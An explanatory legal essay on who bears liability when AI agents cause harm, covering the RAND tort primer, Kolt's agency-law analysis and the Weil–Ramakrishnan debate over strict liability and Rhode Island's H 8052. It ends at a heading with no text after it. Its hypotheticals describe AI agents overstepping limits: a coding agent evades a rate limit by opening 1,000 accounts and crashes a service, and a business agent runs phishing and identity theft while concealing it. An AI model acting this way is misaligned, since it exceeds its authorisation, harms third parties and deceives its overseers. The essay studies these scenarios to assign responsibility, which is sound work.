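# Who should pay when an AI agent causes harm: legal scholars on developers, deployers and users

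## What existing US tort law says: the 2024 RAND primer

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and acts towards a goal with limited human involvement. It can write and run code, open accounts or place orders, and in doing so it can harm people who never used it. Because the agent owns nothing and is not a legal person, anyone who wants compensation has to seek it from the people and firms that developed, deployed or used the agent.

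An AI agent usually involves several parties, which together form a value chain. The developer trains the underlying model. An intermediary fine-tunes that model or builds the software around it (the scaffolding) that turns it into an agent. A deployer runs the agent in its own business or offers it to others, and a user gives it instructions. One firm can have more than one of these roles. For example, OpenAI both trains models and sells coding agents that run on them. A person whom the agent harms is a third party if they neither used the agent nor agreed to its use.

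In the United States, what these parties owe a third party depends mainly on tort law. A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the victim can sue for damages. Judges have made most of this law case by case, and each state has its own version. In 2024 Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey explained how tort law applies to AI developers in RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 65-page primer for developers, policymakers and other readers without legal training.

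### A coding agent and an overloaded service

In a 2025 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, the podcast host Nathan Labenz put such a case to the law professor Gabriel Weil. A user tells a coding agent to write a script that calls an outside service as fast as possible. The agent runs into the service's limit on requests from one account and gets around it by opening 1,000 accounts. The flood of requests brings the service down. Because of the outage, the service's owner breaks a commitment to another customer and loses a big contract. Labenz could imagine blaming the user for an inconsiderate prompt, the model developer, or the service's owner for weak rate limiting, and was "genuinely very unsure" which was right. Weil called it an edge case.

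Labenz mentioned no intermediary or deployer, so suppose that an intermediary built the coding tool on a developer's model, and that the deployer is a software firm that gives the tool to its staff, including the user. In a second version, suppose a hospital relies on the service for alerts about its patients' medication. During the outage, a nurse misses a dangerous combination of drugs, and a patient suffers a lasting injury. The agent does the same thing in both versions, but the patient has a much better claim than the owner who lost the contract.

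### Negligence

Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The plaintiff (the person suing) has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach was both the factual and the proximate cause of an injury.

The patient's claim is the more conventional one. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that everyone owes a duty to take reasonable care not to harm the person or property of anyone their activities foreseeably put at risk, whether or not they have a contract with them. So the patient can at least try to sue any of the four parties, and whether each one breached its duty is a separate question. For example, the user may have known that the tool tended to get round limits and still asked for maximum speed. The deployer may have let it run unsupervised, the intermediary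 may have given it the power to open accounts without asking, or the developer may never have tested whether its model respects rate limits.

On factual cause, the court asks whether the patient would have escaped injury if the defendant had taken the missing precaution. If the service would have crashed that night anyway, the claim fails. On proximate cause, the court asks whether this sort of injury was a foreseeable risk of the careless act. A developer's lawyer would strongly contest this point, because the coding task is remote from the injury in the hospital ward and a nurse's mistake is the last step before it. Van der Merwe and colleagues discuss a similar case in which a user tells a model to make money and it hacks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended or predicted. They think it plausible that the developer is liable if it failed to take reasonable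 precautions against such a malfunction.

How much care is reasonable? The federal judge Learned Hand gave the best-known answer in 1947, in *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. A precaution is due when its burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* times the size of the loss *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Where a precaution only lowers the risk, *P* is the drop in probability that it brings. Suppose the intermediary could add a check that stops the agent from opening a second account anywhere until the user approves, at a cost of $50,000 a year. Across all the tool's users, the yearly chance of an injury like the patient's is 1 in 100 without the check and 1 in 500 with it. The injury costs $10 million. The check then avoids an expected loss of 0.008 × $10 million, or $80,000 a year, and leaving it out is negligent. If the check cost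 $100,000, leaving it out would be reasonable, and the patient would recover nothing on this ground even though the agent caused the outage. (The figures are invented, and juries rarely do the sum. They hear an instruction about reasonable care, and the formula is one way of making sense of it.)

Weil argues that courts ask this question narrowly. When a driver hits a pedestrian, courts do not ask whether the trip was worth the risk to pedestrians, or whether a smaller car would have done. Weil expects them to treat AI the same way, asking whether a readily available technique would have prevented the injury but not whether the developer should have released such a model at all. If no known technique would have kept the agent to one account, the developer would not be liable.

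The general duty covers persons and property, and the law recognises only more limited duties for other kinds of injury. If a crash breaks no hardware and wipes no data, the owner of the service has a purely economic loss, and courts generally refuse to make a merely careless stranger pay for that. They worry about liability with no stopping point, because an outage costs the service money, then its customers, then their customers. In 2019 the California Supreme Court applied this reasoning to businesses that lost trade when a gas leak drove residents out of a Los Angeles neighbourhood, and held that they could not recover the loss in negligence. There are exceptions, which vary by state, for instance where the parties have a special relationship. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) urges courts to extend the duty to economic injury where a model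 behaves much like a serious human wrongdoer.

That leaves the owner with narrower claims. Weil first thought of breach of contract. If the terms of service allow one account per customer, whoever agreed to them has broken them. The owner could bring this claim against the user or the deployer, but not the developer, which never agreed to the terms. Courts also recognise trespass to chattels for interference that impairs someone else's computer system, but that tort requires intent, and no human involved meant to open 1,000 accounts.

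### Routes that do not depend on a careless defendant

Products liability makes manufacturers and sellers liable for harm caused by a defective product. Lawyers call this liability strict, but Weil's account of the three kinds of defect shows that the label is only partly accurate. A manufacturing defect occurs when a single unit departs from its specification. An AI example might be a model shipped with the wrong weights (the numbers that training produces), which is not the main concern here. A warning defect is missing safety information, such as a manual that omits the tool's tendency to open accounts. Most cases would involve design defects, where the usual test is whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury without sacrificing too much in price and performance. This test is close to Hand's weighing of costs and risks. Weil therefore thinks that products liability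 adds little to negligence, except that it makes proof easier because the plaintiff can show that a design was unreasonable without identifying who acted carelessly.

Some states go further. Under a consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and under the malfunction doctrine a jury may infer a defect from the way the product failed. An agent that opens 1,000 accounts on its own initiative looks defective under either approach. But products liability covers only products, not services, and only those sold by a commercial seller on the general market. On Weil's reading, this excludes free models and models fine-tuned for a single customer. The owner of the service again has a weaker claim than the patient, because products liability, too, mainly protects against physical injury and property damage.

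True strict liability, under which taking care is no defence, applies to abnormally dangerous activities. Weil's examples are blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger. Courts consider how large the risk is, how far reasonable care can reduce it, how valuable the activity is and how common it is. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI development could conceivably qualify, since only a few firms do it and the risks may be unusually large. But they also note that courts seldom add to the list of such activities, and typically don't hold manufacturers strictly liable on this basis once a dangerous object has left their hands. A coding tool in everyday commercial use is a weak candidate. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* concedes that courts have traditionally considered the risk of physical harm, not financial loss, which makes the case of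 the lost contract weaker still.

Vicarious liability makes one party liable for another's tort, as an employer is for torts an employee commits within the scope of the job. If a deployer's employee carelessly prompts an AI agent and causes harm, the deployer is liable under this existing rule. The rule is harder to apply when every human took care and only the agent went wrong. An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot commit a tort for which someone else could be liable. A court would need a new theory to treat the agent like an employee.

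When several parties are liable, the damages have to be divided among them. Say the patient wins $6 million, and the jury assigns 50% of the fault to the intermediary, 30% to the developer and 20% to the deployer. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the full $6 million from the developer, which can then seek $3 million from the intermediary and $1.2 million from the deployer. If the intermediary is bankrupt, the other defendants have to cover its share. Many states have moved some way toward making each defendant pay only its own share, and in a state that does so fully, the patient would lose the bankrupt intermediary's $3 million. Weil thinks allocation is fairly easy for closed models, because the developer, intermediary and customer can agree on shares in their contracts. With open weights, which anyone can download and build on, the developer may have no contract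 with the firm that made the agent, and courts would have to decide case by case whether the model or the scaffolding created the risk.

### What the primer finds

Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey organize the primer by legal doctrine. After a technical review, they cover negligence, products liability, abnormally dangerous activities and public nuisance (unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares). They then discuss two possible shields for developers: the First Amendment's protection of speech, and Section 230, the federal statute that protects online services from liability for what others post. They use legal analysis to forecast what courts would do, since in 2024 there was little if any case law on general-purpose models.

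The law blogger barnoldlaw (2024), in *AI Liability*, reprints the RAND primer's key findings. The first is that developers already face considerable exposure to liability. The ordinary duty of care applies to them by default, even if no legislature passes an AI liability statute, and the risk is greatest for firms that build or release models without rigorous safety procedures.

Industry custom matters a great deal in deciding whether a developer was negligent. If most firms take a certain precaution, courts will usually treat its absence as strong evidence of negligence. So if other makers of coding agents have them stop and ask at a rate limit, a maker that does not risks being found negligent. Following custom is less decisive, and a firm that does so can still be held liable. In 1932 Learned Hand held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios, although most of the trade had none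 either. Weil, in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It?*, is more pessimistic about victims' prospects, arguing that developers pay only if they skipped well-established precautions that the plaintiff can prove would have prevented the harm. The two accounts are compatible, because the RAND primer warns careless developers, while Weil worries about harm from developers who took every standard precaution.

The primer expresses uncertainty about liability for misuse by a third party. Most American courts will hold a defendant liable for negligently enabling someone else to do harm if that harm was reasonably foreseeable. But foreseeability is open to interpretation. Public warnings about misuse, and the safeguards that leading developers already install, suggest that the danger was foreseeable, while the fact that many of these harms have never happened before suggests that it was not. Some courts may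 refuse to impose liability even for foreseeable misuse, as some have in cases against gun makers.

A pending suit, *Joshi v. OpenAI*, tests this. The widow of a man killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack (Rinkerman 2026, *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*). OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known of the plan and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In the coding example, the user wanted speed and did not mean to hurt anyone, so the developer could not shift the blame to a criminal, though it could still argue that the prompt was careless.

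The primer's key findings touch on open release only by advising developers to release systems in ways that minimise the chance that third parties will remove the safeguards. This is hard to do with open weights, since anyone who downloads a model can retrain it. Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, argues that under conventional tort principles, developers don't gain immunity by giving a model away, however generous their motive. If that is right, the developer of a free model may avoid products liability because there is no commercial seller, but still be liable for negligence.

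Differences between state laws add to the uncertainty. The coding tool might come from California, the service from Texas and the patient from Ohio, and which state's law applies depends on complex rules, based partly on where the harm occurred. Juries then apply broad standards to unfamiliar facts. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey expect that the cost and risk of litigation will often push developers or their insurers into expensive settlements. They suggest that developers reduce their exposure by evaluating models for dangerous capabilities, fine-tuning them to limit unsafe behaviour, monitoring models that customers use over the internet, guarding the weights against theft and installing robust safeguards against misuse. They also encourage safety-minded firms to publish such practices through industry bodies, because a practice that becomes customary raises the standard for everyone else.

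The primer is only a partial guide to the coding agent case. It concerns developers and large-scale harm, and some of the problems it covers, such as damages that exceed everything a company owns, do not arise from one outage. It offers much less on what a deployer must supervise or a user must foresee. Van der Merwe and colleagues, writing in the same year, explicitly left users and fine-tuners to later work.

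### Is AI software a product?

The primer devotes a section to whether AI systems count as products. The same year, its lead author wrote with van der Merwe and Anderljung that there was little case law on the question, and that the most common answer appeared to be no, except where the software was part of a physical object. They added that some states might well decide otherwise.

A federal court in Florida has provisionally treated a chatbot app as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide after long exchanges with a chatbot on the Character.AI app, sued the company and Google. The company argued that products liability does not apply to a service or to intangible ideas. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She wrote that courts do not generally treat ideas or words as products, but that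 the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged defects included the lack of any check on users' ages.

Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, thinks that line is illusory because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it expresses. The objection has force for a chatbot, whose alleged harm comes through words, but less for a coding agent. Opening 1,000 accounts is conduct, and a missing check on that conduct looks like a plain design flaw. The judge cited a 2022 Florida decision that is closer to the patient's situation. A Lyft driver had struck the plaintiff, and the court treated the Lyft app as a product because the claim arose from a defect in the app.

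Garcia also bears on liability along the value chain, because the judge allowed a claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component part. Rinkerman says a component maker is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker substantially participated in integrating it into the finished product and the integration caused the defect. Goldman fears that any firm offering a model for others to build on could now be strictly liable for what they build. For the coding tool, much would depend on whether the fault lay in the model's tendency to get round limits or in the permissions the intermediary gave it. A developer that only sold access to a non-defective model would have a good defence.

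Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling settled. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* treats it as a real change, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question of whether software is a product as still open. The cautious reading is better, because one trial court was applying Florida law to unproven allegations, and the parties settled in January 2026 before any ruling on the merits or appeal.

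California has not settled the matter either. In February 2026 a judge there coordinated a group of suits over suicides and other harms as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court, 2026), but that name does not decide whether products liability applies. In March a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users, although the court was unwilling to extend products liability to social media, as SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports. In May Google argued in a motion that a chatbot's changing outputs are not suitable targets for products liability at all, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026).

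The patient's lawyers would therefore plead both product liability and negligence, and rely mainly on negligence. The owner of the service would gain little from a ruling that the coding tool is a product, because a lost contract would still not count as property damage.

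## Kolt's "Governing AI Agents": what agency law can and cannot settle

The rule that makes employers liable for their employees' torts is part of agency law, the common-law rules for a person (the agent) who acts on behalf of another (the principal) and under the principal's control. For example, a lawyer is a client's legal agent, and a sales representative is a company's. In *Governing AI Agents*, published in the *Notre Dame Law Review*, Kolt (2026) asks what we can learn about AI agents from these rules.

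Kolt uses agency law as an "analytic lens", a source of principles and vocabulary, and does not argue that courts should apply it directly to AI agents. One reason is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a 2006 summary of the common law by the American Law Institute, whose summaries courts often follow. An agency relationship arises only when both sides agree to it, and under the Restatement a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent. The drafters treated programs as instruments of the people who use them, though they qualified this with the words "at present".

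Kolt's other framework comes from economics. A principal-agent problem arises when one party relies on another whose goals may differ and whose work is hard to check. Economists call the resulting losses agency costs, which include the harm from bad or selfish work and whatever the principal spends on contracts and supervision. The economic theory covers more relationships than the law does. Economists treat company directors as agents of the shareholders, for instance, although the law does not. Kolt uses economics to explain why delegation goes wrong and draws on the common law for principles to deal with it.

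He sees AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that reliably pursue the goals people intend, as a new version of this old problem. Instructions always leave something out, and a capable system may achieve the part of a goal that is easy to measure at the expense of the rest.

### An AI agent told to make $1 million

Kolt's main example is an instruction devised by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind: make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months, starting with $100,000. It raises four problems.

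The user cannot easily tell beforehand whether a general-purpose assistant can run a shop. Afterwards the user can see the profit, but not necessarily how the AI agent earned it. Economists call this information asymmetry. Agency law addresses it with a duty of disclosure. Under section 8.11 of the Restatement, a legal agent must make reasonable efforts to pass on facts the principal would want to know. A human programmer who had opened 1,000 accounts to get round a rate limit would have to tell the client. Kolt finds it reasonable to expect the same of AI agents, but the duty depends on what the agent knows or should know, and researchers cannot yet establish reliably what a language model knows or whether it reports this accurately.

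The instruction also leaves open which platform to use, what to sell and how to advertise it, so the AI agent's authority is unclear. A legal agent must reasonably infer what the principal wants, and sometimes must ask. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, give the example of an employer who tells an assistant to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant pays FedEx $150, although the postal service would have charged $75. The assistant probably had implied authority, because a reasonable person could believe that the employer would agree. On the same test, a request for speed hardly authorises 1,000 accounts. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, had already compared implied authority with value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act acceptably when their instructions are incomplete. Kolt suggests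 building AI agents that are uncertain about their users' goals and therefore ask more often, though each question reduces the benefit of delegating.

A legal agent also owes the principal loyalty, and so may not take a secret commission or use the principal's confidential information for someone else (sections 8.02 and 8.05). An AI agent running a shop earns no money for itself, but the company that supplies it may have deals with other businesses. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, cites a 2026 test of 23 language models by Wu and colleagues, in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. Loyalty to the user does little to protect third parties, though. The coding agent that brought down the service, if anything, followed its user's request for speed too closely. Kolt therefore wants AI agents to serve a wider range of interests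 than the user's, but leaves open whose interests count and how to weigh them.

Finally, the AI agent may delegate part of the job, such as advertising, to other AI agents. Under section 3.15, a legal agent who appoints a subagent is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. Normally a legal agent may appoint one only if it has reason to believe the principal consents, or in an emergency when it can't reach the principal. An AI agent cannot take on that responsibility, since nobody can sue it. Kolt's example is AutoGPT, an unreliable early system that could create its own subagents. The example shows the age of the first draft of *Governing AI Agents* (2024). More recently, *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, proposed a framework for AI agents that delegate to one another or to people. Each handover would transfer authority,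 responsibility and accountability, and would specify everyone's role. A record of these handovers could help a court work out what went wrong, but a person or firm would still have to pay.

### Why the restraints on human agents work poorly

Principals control human agents by giving them incentives, watching them and punishing misconduct. Kolt doubts that any of these works well on AI agents.

A share of the profits gives a human shop manager a reason to work hard, but an AI agent has no interest in money unless someone builds it in. As the philosopher Matthew Oliver points out, building it in creates the conflict of interest that agency law is meant to control. Incentives also address disloyalty, a common cause of harm by human agents, but AI agents often cause harm because they are incompetent, as when a customer-service agent misstates a company's policy in an unfamiliar situation.

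AI agents are hard to monitor because they work so fast and at such a large scale. A user who checks every step gains little from delegating. Another AI system could do the checking, but it might have the same faults, and monitoring only identifies problems. Kolt acknowledges that software has one advantage over people, because it can keep a detailed record of everything it does. Developers can also read a model's intermediate reasoning, although this may not accurately reflect how the model reached its decision. In the coding example, the patient's lawyers could use a log to see what the user asked for and when the AI agent began opening accounts.

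Human agents who breach their duties risk dismissal, fines, prison or a ruined reputation. A user can usually switch off an AI agent, but that doesn't help people it has already harmed, and the other penalties don't deter software. The threat of liability can make someone more careful only if it falls on the people and firms behind the AI agent.

### Who should be liable

Kolt divides the problem of liability into three questions: who should be liable, in what circumstances, and by what standard of care.

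Deciding who should be liable is difficult because of the "many hands" problem, in which many people contribute to a harm and each can plausibly blame the others. The political scientist Dennis Thompson described this problem among public officials in 1980, and Helen Nissenbaum later applied it to computing. In the coding example, the developer can blame the permissions that the intermediary gave the tool, the intermediary can blame the user's prompt, and the user can blame the model. All three can also blame the AI agent's autonomy.

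Applying agency law naively to AI could discourage oversight. Whether a principal is liable for a legal agent's torts depends partly on how much control the principal has over the agent's work. A shop is usually liable when its delivery driver hits someone, but not when an independent courier does. Kolt, drawing on Oliver, points out that if liability follows control, an operator can escape liability by controlling its AI agent less. Suppose one deployer makes its staff approve every account that the coding tool opens, while another lets the tool run all night unsupervised. The first deployer is more careful, but a court that looked only at control would be more likely to hold it liable.

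Kolt proposes looking instead at each party's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to remedy it. A court or legislature could consider who had access to safety-test results, who could change the AI agent's design or operation, and who had the money to take precautions or pay compensation. This removes the perverse incentive, because a deployer that chose not to supervise the agent still had the ability to do so.

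In the coding example, the developer is well placed both to prevent the harm and to pay for it. It can test whether its model respects rate limits, retrain it if it doesn't, and afford a large damages award. The user has little information, no influence over the design and probably not much money. The deployer is somewhere in between, since it can restrict what the tool may do on its own systems.

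The intermediary is the awkward case. Its check on second accounts still costs $50,000 a year and avoids an expected loss of $80,000 (0.008 × $10 million), but this time the intermediary is a start-up with $1 million in assets and no insurance. It cannot lose more than it has, so the check saves it only

0.008 × $1 million = $8,000 a year

and it has a financial reason to leave the check out. If the start-up alone is liable, the patient recovers at most a tenth of the loss. If the developer alone is liable, the patient recovers everything, but the start-up has no reason of its own to add the check. The developer would have to insist on it, which would be worthwhile because the developer faces the full $80,000. It could do so by contract if the model is closed, but probably not if the weights are open.

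Kolt does not explain which factor should prevail when one party is best able to prevent the harm and another is best able to pay. Joint and several liability would account for both, but it covers only parties that are otherwise liable, and existing tort law does not make anyone liable merely for being able to pay. Making ability to pay a basis for liability would therefore require a new rule, most likely from a legislature.

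### When, and by what standard of care

Kolt finds the Restatement more helpful on when liability arises. Under section 7.04, a principal is liable for a legal agent's tort if the conduct was within the agent's actual authority or if the principal later ratified it. The user in the coding example did not authorise 1,000 accounts, but would come closer to ratifying them if they found out and let the script keep running.

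Section 7.05 goes further and makes a principal liable for harm that results from its own negligence in selecting, training, retaining, supervising or otherwise controlling the legal agent. Kolt suggests a comparable rule for firms that design, deploy and supervise AI agents. A deployer that kept the coding tool after seeing it bypass other limits would be an obvious defendant. The rule would also counteract the perverse incentive, because a failure to supervise can itself be negligent. A court would not have to decide whether software can commit a tort, since the fault is the firm's own. For the same reason, though, the rule would add little to the patient's existing claim in ordinary negligence.

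Neither section does much for the owner of the service, because both presuppose a tort and the lost contract is a purely economic loss.

Under section 7.05, as in negligence generally, a principal pays only for foreseeable harm. Kolt is unsure that this limit suits AI agents, whose behaviour is highly unpredictable and, for now, hard for outsiders to examine. Whether a harm counts as foreseeable depends largely on how specifically a court describes it. Hardly anyone would have predicted 1,000 accounts and a missed drug warning, but a developer might well foresee that a model told to go as fast as possible would get round a rate limit and overload something. Kolt does not propose a replacement for foreseeability. Dropping the limit without replacing it would make firms pay for accidents they had no reason to expect, which comes close to strict liability.

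Kolt bases the standard of care on section 8.08, which requires a legal agent to act with the care, competence and diligence that agents normally show in similar circumstances, taking account of any special skills. By analogy, an AI agent built for coding would have to meet a higher standard than a general assistant that also writes code. This seems reasonable, but Kolt worries that well-resourced developers such as OpenAI and Google would then avoid building specialised agents and leave the market to poorer firms whose products are less reliable and less safe. Whether that would happen depends on how the extra liability compares with the revenue, and Kolt offers no estimate of either. The analogy is also weaker for harm to third parties, such as a hospital patient, than for harm to users, such as someone whose AI agent wrote a bad script, because a legal agent owes this duty only to the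 principal.

### Objections and replies

Desai and Riedl, a law professor and a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, are even warier than Kolt of treating AI agents as legal agents. They use agency law "only by analogy", as a list of harms to avoid, and then look for software that can prevent them. Many online services already require users to log in and verify their payment details, and limit how fast they can send requests. Developers could also train AI agents to be loyal to their users and to disclose whom they act for. In their view, Kolt judges AI agents by restraints designed for people, finds those restraints inadequate, and then offers broad principles when engineers need specifications. They also object that he neglects third parties, especially those who make a contract through an agent and need to know whom it represents.

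The coding example is difficult for Desai and Riedl's argument because the AI agent got around the service's rate limit. Stricter identity checks might have stopped it, but no safeguard works every time. Kolt's best answer is that somebody still has to pay for the remaining accidents, and that the prospect of paying gives firms a reason to install safeguards. He also supports some of the same tools, including activity logs and identifiers for AI agents. He discusses harm to third parties, but not their position in contracts.

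Desai and Riedl also fear that relying on agency law will lead courts to grant software legal personhood, which would let companies blame the software for their own failures. Air Canada tried a version of this argument after its chatbot misinformed a customer, and lost. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, would rework agency law's tools instead of abandoning them. Lee agrees that these tools cannot currently deal with "shadow principals", parties in the background of the user's relationship with an AI agent.

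Eliza Mik, who reviewed Kolt's article for Jotwell in 2025, has doubts about the word "agent", which means different things in law and in computing. Kolt calls AI agents actors, not tools, without explaining when a tool becomes an actor or whether autonomy is a matter of degree. Mik prefers to think of them as software, which has always done things its users did not intend. Kolt partly answers her in a footnote, which suggests that agency could be a spectrum, and that the case for applying agency law grows stronger as an AI agent becomes more autonomous. But the same footnote quotes the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, who thinks agency law stops being useful at that point, because a principal is not liable for acts beyond the agent's authority. The better reply is that Kolt's test of liability does not depend on the label. A court can ask who could have prevented the outage, and who can pay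 for it, whether or not the coding tool counts as an actor.

Cheong and colleagues argue that the analogy fails because agency law assumes one principal and one agent. An AI agent's behaviour depends on the firm that trained the model, the firm that hosts it, the developer of the application and the user, and the user cannot see or change most of what the others did. They think the rule on employers' liability also fits badly. Courts decide whether an employee was acting within the scope of the job partly by looking for personal motives, which an AI agent does not have in the usual sense.

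Kolt can accept most of this, since he does not propose to apply the doctrine directly and makes much the same observation when he discusses the many hands problem. He could add that agency law already has rules for an agent with several principals (section 3.16), though these assume that the principals appointed the agent together. Cheong and colleagues also propose a test close to his, placing liability on whoever is best positioned to manage the risk.

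Cheong and colleagues go further than Kolt on the problem of proof. The patient cannot see the developer's test results or the intermediary's hidden instructions to the model, and so may be unable to show which was at fault. They suggest shifting the burden of proof to defendants who control the evidence, presuming the better-placed party liable until it proves otherwise, and imposing strict liability for certain kinds of harm.

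## Weil's strict liability for developers and Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence

Gabriel Weil of Touro University wants developers to pay for some harms however careful they were. Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale, lead author of the RAND primer, thinks negligence is the better basis for liability, provided courts extend it. They disagree about both policy and what courts would do under existing law.

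### The gap in negligence

Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, describes a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides that the easiest way is to send phishing emails and steal people's identities, and it hides this so well that a careful user would not notice. If nobody yet knows how to stop a model from doing this, the developer has skipped no known precaution, so under a negligence rule the victims bear the loss.

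Negligence also gives developers little reason to invent better precautions. Suppose $5 million of research would produce a technique that prevents $20 million of injuries to third parties. A developer that already follows best practice owes nothing for those injuries, so the research would only cost it money. Under strict liability it would have to pay for them, so the research would save it $15 million overall. Third parties also can't put pressure on the developer by switching to a competitor, as injured users can, because they were never customers.

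Ramakrishnan thinks this underestimates negligence, because releasing a dangerous model can itself be careless even if nothing would have made it safer. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug that it knows or should know is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan expects juries to have little sympathy for a developer that calls its model's behaviour unpredictable, and found no case in which an AI developer had tried this defence. When the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT, the company instead answered that it had tested the model thoroughly.

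*Lance* best supports Ramakrishnan's argument when a product does more harm than good. A coding tool that thousands of firms use safely doesn't fit that description, so a court would probably look for a missing safeguard, as Weil predicts. Ramakrishnan's argument is more convincing for a model that encourages suicide or steals.

They also disagree about causation. Weil points out that the victim must prove both that the developer tested too little and that more testing would have prevented the injury. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax this second requirement when the carelessness is clear. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court let the factfinder infer causation where a careless act had raised the risk of the kind of accident that followed.

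### Rhode Island's bill

Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, for cases like the phishing business. The bill would make a developer pay when its AI system behaves in a way that would count as a tort in a human, provided that no user or intermediary meant this to happen or had good reason to expect it. The Cognitive Revolution reports that Weil has worked on legislation in New York with the same aim. Four representatives introduced a later Rhode Island bill, H 8052 (*An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure*), on 27 February 2026, and it went to the House Judiciary Committee.

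H 8052 defines a developer as anyone who trains a model or fine-tunes an existing one. An intermediary that fine-tunes a model is therefore a developer, and could be strictly liable for a bad tendency the original model already had. An intermediary that only writes scaffolding is not a developer. The definition of fine-tuning refers to a "covered model", but the bill never defines that term.

Under the bill, a developer is liable for an injury, whatever care it took, if two conditions hold. First, the AI system factually and proximately caused the injury through conduct that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if an adult human of sound mind did it. Second, no user or intermediary intended that conduct or brought it about through negligence. The bill makes an exception for defamation.

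Many torts and crimes depend on what the wrongdoer knew or intended. H 8052 presumes that the AI system had whatever mental state a human would have had when acting in the same way. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, but not by arguing that AI systems cannot have mental states.

The developer has two complete defences. The first is to show that its model met the standard of care for humans who do the same job, for instance because a competent doctor would also have missed the diagnosis. The second is that the injury came from a "capabilities failure", in which the model performed worse than the user expected but did nothing that would be tortious or criminal if a human did it.

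Both defences also block ordinary negligence claims, so the bill would leave some victims worse off than they are now. An example that Ramakrishnan uses against vicarious liability shows how. A model tells a user that a poisonous mushroom is edible, after looking it up in a database that the developer supplied. The model may have been as careful as a human who trusted a reference book, while the developer was careless in choosing the database. Today the user could try to sue the developer for that carelessness, although the First Amendment might be an obstacle. H 8052 would give the developer a complete defence.

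In the coding example, a human programmer who opened 1,000 accounts to get round a rate limit would probably be negligent, so the patient would not have to prove that the developer was negligent. The patient would still have trouble proving proximate cause, because of the nurse's mistake. The bill would help the owner of the service more than the patient. Trespass to chattels requires intent, which no human had, but the bill would presume that the coding agent had it. The owner would still need to persuade a court that a lost contract is an "injury", which the bill does not define.

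The patient can recover less when someone other than the developer was careless. In this example, the developer took reasonable care, but the intermediary left out a check on second accounts that would have prevented an expected loss of $80,000 a year. If the check would have cost $100,000, leaving it out was reasonable, and the developer pays the full $10 million. If it would have cost $50,000, leaving it out was negligent, so the second condition fails and the patient can sue only the intermediary, a start-up with $1 million.

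A slightly careless user has the same effect. Suppose the user had once seen the tool bypass a limit and asked for maximum speed anyway. If that was negligent and led to the 1,000 accounts, the developer's strict liability disappears, even if the user deserves only 5% of the blame. In this case the user's employer would have to pay, but the victim of a careless freelancer might recover very little. The bill doesn't say whether a deployer that gives the tool to its staff counts as a user. Developers would also have a strong reason to blame their customers. A better rule would keep the developer liable alongside the careless party and let it recover a share of the damages from that party.

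### Misuse and open weights

Because of the second condition, H 8052 does not impose strict liability for deliberate misuse. Weil treats misuse separately from misalignment, in which the AI system does something nobody asked for. A developer that enables misuse can still be liable in negligence, or strictly liable if a court classifies releasing its model as an abnormally dangerous activity.

A developer that releases open weights has no contract through which to charge users for the risk or require safeguards. H 8052 nevertheless makes no exception for such models, and a hobbyist who fine-tunes one becomes a developer under the bill. The Future of Life Institute's model bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), would make frontier developers strictly liable only for catastrophic harm. It would cover open-weight models for five years and exempt downstream parties.

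Ramakrishnan warns that strict liability could encourage developers to release models openly because harm would be harder to trace to them. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can log how customers use it, but after a cyberattack with a downloaded model, victims may be unable to prove which model the attacker used. Developers have this incentive to choose open release, the riskier option, under any liability rule, but under negligence they also have to consider that a jury may find the release itself careless.

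Some effects of open release are too indirect for either rule to cover. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, thinks Meta could plausibly be liable if terrorists built a bioweapon with a modified version of a model it had released. But if Chinese labs learned from the model, OpenAI hurried to stay ahead, and OpenAI's next system hurt someone, no court would make Meta pay. Weil therefore accepts that open release may need some direct regulation.

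### Punitive damages for near misses

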